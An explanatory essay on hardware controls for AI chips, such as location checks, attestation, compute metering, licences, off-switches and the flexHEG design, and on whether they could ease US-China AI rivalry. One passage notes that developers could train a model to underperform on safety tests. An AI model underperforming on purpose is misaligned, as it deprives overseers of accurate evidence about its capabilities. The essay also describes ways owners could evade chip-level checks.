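# Hardware Controls on AI Chips and the Stability of Great-Power Competition

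## AI chips, state rivalry and the meaning of stability

Hardware controls on AI chips are functions built into the chips or their enclosures that report where or how the chips are running, or that block some uses. The United States is interested in them mainly as an aid to export policy, because it restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has had no dependable way of knowing where exported chips end up. Some researchers propose that the United States and China could also use these controls to prove to each other that they are keeping to limits on AI development, or could fill their data centers with chips that will not run forbidden work. Whether this would make the competition between them less dangerous depends on both engineering and strategy.

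Such a function is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help to restrict use or verify compliance with rules. Ordinary products already contain them. Apple's iPhone has one that blocks unauthorised applications, and Google uses one to check remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers.

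*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides proposals for AI chips into those that report to outsiders how developers train models and those that enforce rules on the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) further divides reporting into monitoring what the hardware is doing and verifying a particular claim about it. For rival states, the distinction between reporting and restricting matters most. A report changes nothing until a government acts on it, whereas a restriction takes effect without anyone deciding anything at the time. This makes restrictions attractive, but it is also why a state might fear having them in its own data centers.

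### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run them. More compute has fairly reliably meant more capable models, and O'Gara and colleagues report that the amount used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. That makes compute worth controlling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on which much of the later literature builds, argues that control is feasible because governments can detect compute, deny it to particular users and count it, and because its supply chain is very narrow.

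A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, housed in a site with the power supply and cooling of a heavy industrial plant, and such sites are visible from above. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the flagship AI data center of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Denying access to chips is also simple in principle, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, or can rent it out and later stop. This is not possible with a published algorithm or a leaked dataset, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips also have measurable specifications (operations per second, memory, the bandwidth of the links between them), so an inspector can calculate the total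 capacity of a stockpile, whereas a country's engineering talent can't be added up this way.

Compute is still not easy to control, though it is easier to control than the alternatives. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that training spread across many sites would be harder to spot. Satellite images also cannot show what the chips in a building are computing. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would provide that information. As algorithms and chips improve, a given capability takes less hardware each year, so CNAS concludes that export controls meant to withhold a fixed capability have to keep widening.

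The AI chip supply chain depends on a few firms because each step is extremely hard to copy. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make, and South Korean firms dominate the supply of the fast memory beside the processor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most of the key firms are in countries allied with the United States. They also note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule limited to them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

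Chipmaking may not stay concentrated in so few firms. Ansari argues that the mechanisms an international treaty would most need are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The concentration may last about as long as both stages combined.

### The United States and China in late 2026

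The United States leads China by months in models and by a very wide margin in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average and never by less than four. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* more recently put the usual lag at around six. Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, had the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind on benchmark scores in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), though a small gap in points on one benchmark need not mean a small gap in time. There is no such dispute about chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it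 cannot get foreign memory. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall in other ways. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote use of data centers abroad and another fifth to smuggled chips. In November BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule against such remote use, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the next flagship model from the developer Zhipu could slip into 2027 as a result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects the gap to widen for now, but told VOA that the shift to domestic chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions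 over time.

### Strategic stability

Most of the terms used to judge whether a rivalry is dangerous come from the nuclear age. Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to engage in an arms race. A rivalry can meet one of these conditions without the other.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks likely. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles are the standard example of a weapon that supports it. An attacker cannot expect to find them all, so the country it strikes can still retaliate. This leaves little reason to attack first, and a country that gets an alarm loses little by waiting to see whether it is false.

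Arms-race stability means that neither side sees much to gain from building more weapons, or much to fear from holding back. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow each worried that the other's missile defences would blunt its retaliation, and the obvious response was to build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 removed that reason to build by limiting both to a small number of defensive sites, though the United States withdrew in 2002. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention missile defence as a case where states could foresee that a technology would undermine deterrence and write a treaty about it without special hardware. They are much less confident about technologies that nobody has foreseen.

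Crisis stability and arms-race stability both apply to AI. A state that expects its rival's AI programme to produce a decisive advantage may want to sabotage or attack the programme while it still can, which is a problem of crisis stability. A state that hopes to gain the advantage first may rush its training runs and cut short its safety tests, which is the arms-race problem.

### The security dilemma

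States can reach this point without wanting to. A country that arms only to protect itself still makes its neighbours less safe, and once they respond, it may be worse off than when it began. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

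AI does badly on at least the second count, since a data center that trains a model for drug design looks the same as one that trains a model for breaking into networks. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the dilemma would work under an agreement. A party suspects that its competitors are breaking the rules, fears that it will fall behind by keeping them, and speeds up. The others do the same for the same reason, so all of them end up racing even if no one cheated first.

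The dilemma could become much sharper through feedback, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Aarne and Petrie argue that an early lead could then grow so fast that a laggard could not catch up while the growth continued, and that the leader might develop technologies that undermine existing deterrents, including nuclear ones. Simple arithmetic shows why a short lag might stop being tolerable. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability, however measured, doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to about six weeks, the same six-month lag makes the leader roughly sixteen times as capable or more.

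How far this goes depends on the strength of the feedback, which is probably the largest single uncertainty in the argument. If progress speeds up only modestly, a half-year lag is an annoyance, but if progress speeds up a great deal, the laggard has reason to act before the gap opens and the leader has reason to rush. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement could remove every other danger from AI, including loss of human control, and still leave this fear of being overtaken. Rules about safe development are not enough for stability, because states would also want some assurance about relative power, or at least about their own survival.

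There is also a psychological obstacle. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down comfortably. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that US policy implied that a larger lead was always better. If Beijing takes this seriously, it has good reason to hurry. Qian thinks American anxiety no longer tracks the measured gap in capabilities, so better measurement is less likely to calm it. But part of that anxiety is about a secret advantage that benchmarks would miss, and benchmarks only cover models that testers can access. Evidence about what a rival's chips are doing would bear on that fear more directly.

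### Three ways to rely on chips

Hardware controls on AI chips can serve different policies. A device that checks a chip's location, for example, could be used by an exporter to police its customers or by two rivals to police each other. The politics of these arrangements are so different that an argument for one may count against the other.

**A supplier controls the chips it exports.** These controls bind only the buyer. The supplier's government and the manufacturer operate them, and might check that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country or issue an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows. American plans to track exported chips are of this kind. A buyer might accept such controls to get chips it could not otherwise have, and CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues both suggest that reliable mechanisms would let Washington keep its export restrictions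 narrower. But the controls are meant to preserve the supplier's lead or keep chips from particular users, and they give the buyer no assurance about what the supplier does at home. O'Gara and colleagues write of rules for large-scale computing "agreed by democratic nations", which would leave China under rules it had no part in making. A buyer can also refuse the chips. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

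**Rivals verify each other's compliance.** Both sides promise to accept limits, but each keeps full control of its own chips. Each gives the other signed statements from its hardware about what it has been running. This is a verification-only agreement, and nothing in the chip prevents a breach. The only deterrent is the threat of what the other side would do if it found out. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could get around the agreement by letting some of its chips "go missing", sending them to a secret site and blaming smugglers.

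**Rivals accept chips that enforce common rules.** Both sides are bound by the hardware as well as by their promises, and even a smuggled chip would not run the forbidden computation. Aarne and Petrie describe enforcement as extending verification from what has happened so far to what will happen next. Control belongs to the states or blocs that must sign any change to the rules. One version they discuss would also let each bloc withhold operating licences from much of the others' AI compute. They do not expect blocs to use this veto regularly. It is meant to give a lagging state the leverage to make a leading one slow down or share its technology, but it requires every participant to let a rival shut down part of its economy. The rules would also have to cover nearly all the chips that matter, because a state willing to break them openly could otherwise move the work to chips without the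 mechanism.

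## What chips can report or refuse to do

All three arrangements would rely on the same few functions. A chip can report where it is, what software it is running or how much work it has done. It can also stop when it lacks permission or is linked to too many other chips. Location checks already work on chips in ordinary data centers, but the functions rivals would most need from each other exist mainly as designs.

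### Location verification

A chip could report its GPS position, but satellite signals rarely get through data center walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. It recommends estimating a chip's location from message travel times instead.

A server at a known place, or landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has not used before. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and notes how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

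D = 200 × T

A round trip of 10 ms means 5 ms each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip could be much closer, because congestion and indirect routes slow replies down. Each additional server adds another circle to the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, covering about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip guarantees only that the chip is within 1,500 km. No signal can travel faster than that, but IAPS experimented with real network timings and thought a test based on this limit might fail to clear a correctly placed chip more than half the time. Indirect routes can also make a reading useless. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 ms places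 a chip within 35,600 km of the server, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

More servers near the chips would help a great deal. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips). They timed signals to a machine in Sofia from 30 landmark servers and could not exclude Reykjavik. In another run, 168 landmarks placed a chip within 44 km of the data center where its provider said it was. The nearest landmark received a reply in 0.79 ms, so by the same formula it was at most 79 km from the chip. A third chip was much farther from any landmark, and they could place it only to within 270 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Gdansk, Poland, from Kaliningrad, Russia, which are about 100 km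 apart.

The method costs very little compared with one large data center. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later estimate from the same institute of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have demonstrated the check on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and the institute thought a general rollout might take as little as six months. Nvidia's own reporting software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

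A chip can respond to a location check only if it has power and a network connection. Chips stored in a warehouse don't respond, and neither does a cluster whose owner has disconnected it from the internet for security. The server running the check can't distinguish either from a smuggled cluster that someone is running offline. A missing reply therefore gives investigators a reason to look for a chip but no location to search. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should therefore require location checks that owners cannot switch off, on chips that work only if they can prove where they are. The checks would then restrict the use of chips as well as report their location. Even so, they would not show who was using a chip, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting computing time on chips that are allowed to be in Malaysia.

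The check also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could have a second device answer from the approved address. Tee and Happel (2026) try to avoid using a stored key in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. In their method, parts of a GPU compete to update a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed. That order serves as the chip's fingerprint. The server sends a different random seed each time, which changes the order, so an old answer can't be reused. Across 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

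However, each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the delays the server is trying to measure. An owner who made the computation finish 1 percent sooner would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that such speed-ups would defeat the check. They have also not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature, or that they remain distinct across far more than 24 chips.

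### Attestation

Location verification needs only a signed proof of the chip's identity, but a chip can also sign statements about its software. At start-up, a protected component computes a hash of the chip's firmware, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the firmware. The component signs the hash, and an outside verifier compares it with the hashes of approved versions. The H100 can already do this. Ansari describes how Nvidia fuses keys into each chip at the factory and how the start-up process verifies the firmware's signature. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who want to keep their data hidden from the data center's operator.

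The statement identifies a program but not what it is being used for, and an approved training program can train any model on any data. To report more, the program has to record details such as a hash of the training data or the model's score on a safety test. Attestation then shows that the record came from unaltered software. A developer could use this to prove to a rival's inspectors that it had run a particular test, without handing over the model. Current hardware falls well short of that for the largest models. Ansari notes that the H100's protections cover one GPU at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands, though Nvidia has indicated that later products will protect several together.

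Inspectors could also recompute part of the work. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari describes, the firmware periodically saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and stores hashes of them in a record the inspectors can trust. Inspectors later rerun parts of the training on a cluster both sides trust and check that the results match. Nobody has yet shown that such a protocol can be both efficient and provably secure.

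Attestation and recomputation apply only to chips the verifier knows about. A developer could report truthfully on one cluster while running a forbidden project on another.

### Counting computation

Many proposed limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. To prove that it stayed under a limit like this, a developer needs chips that meter their activity. Each chip records a measure such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, and signs the total for a stated period. Software then adds the totals from every chip in the training run. The developer can prove that the sum is below the limit without revealing the exact figure.

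The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them through the firmware.

Totals are more informative if they cover all the chips a state has declared. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips, and its signed records account for 95 percent of the work those chips could have done in a month. Any hidden work on them then used at most the equivalent of 500 chips for that month. The state can use these records to show that its declared chips did no hidden work beyond that limit, but not to rule out hidden work on undeclared chips.

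But a model's capability depends on more than the computation used to train it. Ansari lists several ways to improve a model without crossing a training limit. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Another way to evade a limit is to record one large training run as many smaller jobs. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that this run could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. To catch this, a verifier has to know which jobs contributed to the same model, and a meter on a single chip can't provide that information.

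Power draw, network traffic and processor use provide some further evidence. Classifiers that use these signals have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. However, the users in those tests did not disguise their workloads, and Ansari found no systematic test against users who do.

### Limits on links between chips

The thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links between them delay the whole cluster. A limit on links would hamper very large training runs without affecting small ones. The mechanism must identify which other devices a chip is communicating with. It can then either sign a description of the cluster or refuse the connection.

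O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how many chips can work together. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed set of chips into a pod. The chips exchange data with each other at full speed but with outside devices only slowly, at less than 1 gigabyte per second in one proposal. However, chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that accepts no new chips cannot have failed ones replaced. In the other, every chip has a cryptographic identity and a cap on the number of chips it may work with, and only an authorised body can raise the cap. Encryption could enforce the cap, because if chips encrypt everything they send each other, whoever issues the decryption keys decides how many can work together.

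Neither version shows what a permitted cluster is computing. Better algorithms are also reducing the need for fast links. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the sites in one such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear how far the method will scale. No one has published an analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without restricting ordinary scientific computing.

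### Operating licences and embedded off-switches

A location check fails if the chip does not respond. An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a short file, signed by the issuer, that states which chip it is for, the licence's serial number and how much work it allows. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, confirms that the licence names the right device, and rejects serial numbers it has already accepted. A meter counts down the allowance, and the chip shuts down or slows when the count reaches zero. One proposal would slow the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

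An issuer learns only how much work someone wants permission to do. Unless the chip also reports on its software, the same licence would cover weather forecasting and weapons design. The issuer also cannot revoke a licence once it is granted. If a licence allows 90 days of work, a chip that disappears today can run for up to 90 more days. Shorter licences reduce that period, but they make data centers more dependent on a working connection and on the issuer's goodwill.

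If one security component does all the checking, an attacker needs to disable only that component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or sending data in one of two directions. When the chip powers on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to the licence issuer, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the operation stops and the chip's results become faulty. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

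The circuit for checking signatures takes up most of each block. Compact versions need fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once designers add defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. But even blocks three times the size would use only about 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

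The number of licences may be a bigger problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two per block per day, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences signed every day. The blocks would also have to be built into new chips. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that uses existing security hardware, which would be quicker to introduce but would again depend on a single component.

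### The flexHEG design

Each mechanism described so far does one job under rules that engineers set in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could do most of these jobs and take new rules after installation. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It can encrypt what leaves the chip, sign statements about the chip's work, and exchange records with other flexHEGs. The design would be open source so that rivals could inspect it.

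Under a limit on training compute, for example, each guarantee processor would record what its chip contributes to a run. The processors would exchange signed records, add them up without double counting, and sign a joint statement that the model took less than the agreed amount of compute. That statement would be enough for a verification-only agreement. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the processors could stop the run once the total reached the limit. They could also require a standard test at intervals during training and stop the run if the model scored too high on a dangerous skill.

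A sealed enclosure holds both processors and the chip's memory. If sensors detect an attempt to break in, separate circuits wipe the private keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. Optionally, these circuits can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. They have no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The guarantee processor can block the chip if its owner fails to install a firmware update about every three months. Requiring updates keeps security fixes current and lets the parties change the rules.

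The design has become less coercive. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a version in which tampering always disabled the chip permanently and several parties had to sign each update. In the 2025 version, both features are optional, and an owner can choose to use the device only to prove claims.

The 2024 report also announced work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts and costing under $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. The enclosure must let out a lot of heat. Ansari also found no published answer to how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic goes through a second processor. *The Open-Weight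 Paradox* (2026) points out that the full mechanism would go mainly into new chips. Engineers might add parts of it to existing chips, but many of those would run for years with few or no guarantees.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review is the most systematic attempt to rate these proposals. Ansari surveyed policy writing from 2022 to 2026 and the relevant engineering literature, merged overlapping ideas into 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-point scale. The scale condenses the nine technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from basic idea to proven product. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions, not new tests. The table separates chip functions from measures that work without them.

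| Rating | What it means | Functions of the chip | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | None | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, attestation with commercial hardware | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
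| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering, proof of training, attestation of workloads, flexHEGs, off-switches, hardware licences | None |
| Speculative | Concept without a clear route to a product | Built-in limits on links, joint control of training runs by several parties | None |

A treaty would most need metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, all of which still require research. A domestic regulator can manage with the mechanisms in the upper half of the table because it can demand records from companies and punish false ones, but a state has no such power over its rival.

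Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Rapid growth in chip production makes deployment easier. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would make up about 6 percent of the total after four years. The calculation fails if a major producer, such as China, leaves the mechanism out.

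The two experiments from May and June 2026 did little to close the gap, because both concern identity and location, which were already closest to practical use. Alpay and Alpay showed that a verifier can recognise a chip's type from delays in its memory. A V100, an H200 and a B200, from three generations of Nvidia hardware, each produced a different pattern. This method could expose a false entry in a chip inventory, but it would not reveal what the chip had computed.

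### Why a chip cannot recognise dangerous work

Metering and licensing deal with technical quantities, whereas governments want to prevent specific harms. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, whatever the model is for. The danger depends on what the data mean and how people use the model, and neither can be determined from the arithmetic. A guarantee processor can also examine the data and code, but it still needs a rule for distinguishing harmful purposes from harmless ones. Blocking the hashes of forbidden datasets is not enough, because changing one character in a file changes its hash.

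Agreements must therefore rely on substitutes. The simplest is a compute limit. But Ansari cites research showing that models far below current thresholds can pose significant risks, and that a limit low enough to catch them would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work. A list of approved training methods would be stricter, but developers would need permission for every new technique.

Testing the model itself comes closest to telling governments what they want to know. However, a developer can train a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. FlexHEGs might be able to verify that no such training took place, but this would be hard without exposing the developer's secrets. Also, probably no one could list every dangerous capability in advance.

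A rule about where a model runs would make some of these judgments unnecessary, because nobody would have to decide which computations were military. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEGs could encrypt a finished model so that only devices in known civilian data centers can use it. A state could then show that it had not installed its civilian models in weapons, but its armed forces could still use the same data centers over a network.

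## How verified limits could reduce the pressure to race

Even a crude rule, such as a cap on training compute, could make the competition less dangerous if it left each government less afraid of what the other was building. The reasoning goes in steps:

1. Each government fears that the other will gain a decisive lead in AI, so both hurry.
2. Both would be safer if both went more slowly, or at least stayed roughly level.
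3. Neither can rely on a promise to do so, because training takes place indoors and a breach might stay hidden until it was too late to respond.
4. Inspectors could check the promise, but they would also learn secrets worth stealing.
5. A chip that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would supply the evidence without the secrets.
6. With that evidence, each side would have less reason to hurry.

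Whether both states would be safer going slowly is a political judgment that hardware controls cannot settle. The rest of the argument depends on two problems that political scientists first described in work on wars and weapons. A state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a promise, and it may be unable to show that it is keeping one without revealing too much. James Fearon set out the first problem, and Jane Vaynman helped set out the second. Both have since contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection.

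### Promises a stronger state would not keep

Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise that it will not use its strength later.

Suppose a leading state and a lagging state are dividing stakes worth 100, and either can reopen the division later by force. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and each would lose 10 to war damage whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 50 each. Now suppose the leader's AI programme will soon raise its chance of victory to 90 percent. Fighting will then be worth 80 to the leader, so it will accept no division that leaves the laggard more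 than 20. The leader can promise to stick to the even split, and may mean it, but the laggard can see that keeping the promise will later be against the leader's interest. The laggard can get 40 by fighting now or at most 20 by waiting, so it attacks.

Neither side in this example is misinformed, so better information would not prevent the attack. The attack happens because the shift in power is so large. The leader's chances rise by 40 points, while the two sides together would lose only 20 by fighting. If the leader's chances rose only to 65 percent, fighting would be worth 55 to it, and it could leave the laggard up to 45, which is more than the laggard would get from war. Limits on AI could therefore remove this reason for war without keeping the two states equal, as long as they kept the expected shift in power smaller than the combined losses from fighting over it. Between nuclear powers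 those losses would be enormous, so few shifts would justify an open war. A covert cyberattack on a data center would bring far smaller losses, so a much smaller shift might seem to justify it.

Signed records from chips help with the commitment problem only indirectly, by warning a laggard that a shift is coming while it still has some leverage. Chips that enforce a cap could prevent the shift itself, provided nobody defeats them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that flexHEGs could help through controlled transfers of technology. A leader could install a model on the laggard's own devices, and the laggard could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could not take the model back, so the laggard would not have to rely only on a promise about the future.

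### Evidence that gives too much away

Arms races waste money that both sides would rather keep, yet states seldom agree to stop them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to catch the other in a breach, but too much openness would give a rival information it could use to attack. If catching a breach takes more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one.

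They find this trade-off in the great-power arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. These cases account for nearly 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors who could go anywhere might have established that the country had no forbidden weapons, but they would also have learned where its leaders and defences were, and a main sponsor of the inspections was the country whose bombers Iraq most feared.

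AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. Counting missiles does not let an inspector acquire one, but an inspector with access to a leading model's weights could copy them onto a few storage drives and have the model. An inspector who read the training code could also learn the methods that made the model good.

A chip could reduce how much openness an agreement needs, since a rival could see a signed total without learning anything about the algorithm or the data. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biology laboratory that needs powerful chips to analyse dangerous data. The laboratory could show outsiders that it was doing conventional analysis, and not training a powerful model on the data, without revealing its research. It would also need a way to show that the data could not leave the building to be processed elsewhere.

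Countries would still have to reveal some sensitive information. A claim about a country's whole stock of chips is convincing only if the other side knows roughly how many chips there are and where they are, and a list of data centers is useful to anyone planning to attack them. Searching for undeclared chips also requires inspectors or spies. Hardware controls would therefore reduce the trade-off between verification and security much more for declared sites than for secret ones.

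### Guarantees about relative power

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantees that the chips could be used to prove. Balance-of-power guarantees are meant to stop AI from greatly changing the relative strength of the major states. Sovereignty guarantees let the leader pull ahead but assure the others that its AI will not threaten their survival, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

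The most practical balance-of-power guarantee is a cap on what goes into training, such as the number of operations, the size of the model or the amount of data. But algorithms would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow training that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. The country with more chips could also use those not needed for training to run AI systems that do research, which would help it find better algorithms faster.

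A cap on each country's total data center compute would weaken that feedback, and it would need no special hardware, since tracking the supply of chips would be enough. But it would limit an entire industry. The United States is so far ahead in chips that it would reach a shared cap long before China did, and separate caps would require the two governments to agree on a fair ratio.

Capping capabilities would more directly limit what governments care about, but it would require tests that developers could not cheat, and nobody has such tests. Even if two countries had equally capable models, the one with more compute or more efficient algorithms could run more copies and so gain more economic and military benefit.

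Another approach is to let one state take the lead but have it share the resulting models. A flexHEG could in principle refuse to run a new model until its developer had provided it to specified other states. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow. They think it more likely that states would be expected to share and that ordinary diplomacy would back this expectation, perhaps in return for a market price. A leading state would give up much of what it had raced for, and a country with little compute could not make full use of the models it received.

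States could also give each other a veto over much of their AI compute, or a narrower veto over only training runs that push beyond the current frontier or large new deployments of existing models. The narrower veto is harder to implement because someone has to define the frontier. With either veto, the parties would still have to work out what bargain to strike.

A joint international project would go furthest. The partners would build frontier models together, so they would not need chips that prove claims about the project while keeping its details secret. They would still need evidence that nobody was running a frontier project elsewhere, which flexHEGs might provide. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is a lot to ask politically, but they think something like it could grow out of sharing or vetoes.

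Their last option would limit armed forces instead of AI, keeping them to about their present size, for instance by ruling out huge new fleets of drones. Outsiders could check that fairly well without hardware controls on chips. But a civilian drone fleet might be quick to convert to military use, and AI could add to military strength without any new equipment, through better strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion. In any case, equal AI would not guarantee equal power, because the balance between states also shifts for reasons unrelated to AI.

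### Guarantees about survival

A sovereignty guarantee would require less of the leader, which could keep its advantage and most of the profits. In one version, the leader promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A treaty can cover missile defence, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, but not an invention nobody has foreseen, such as a new way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single first strike. To rule out such inventions, outsiders would have to monitor the leader's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie observe that this may be less absurd than it sounds if AI systems running on flexHEGs do most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

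The other version is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose controlling model has verifiably learned to refuse offensive missions, and they class this among their most speculative ideas. It is also unclear what counts as offensive, since a strike on missile launchers inside enemy territory might be either attack or defence.

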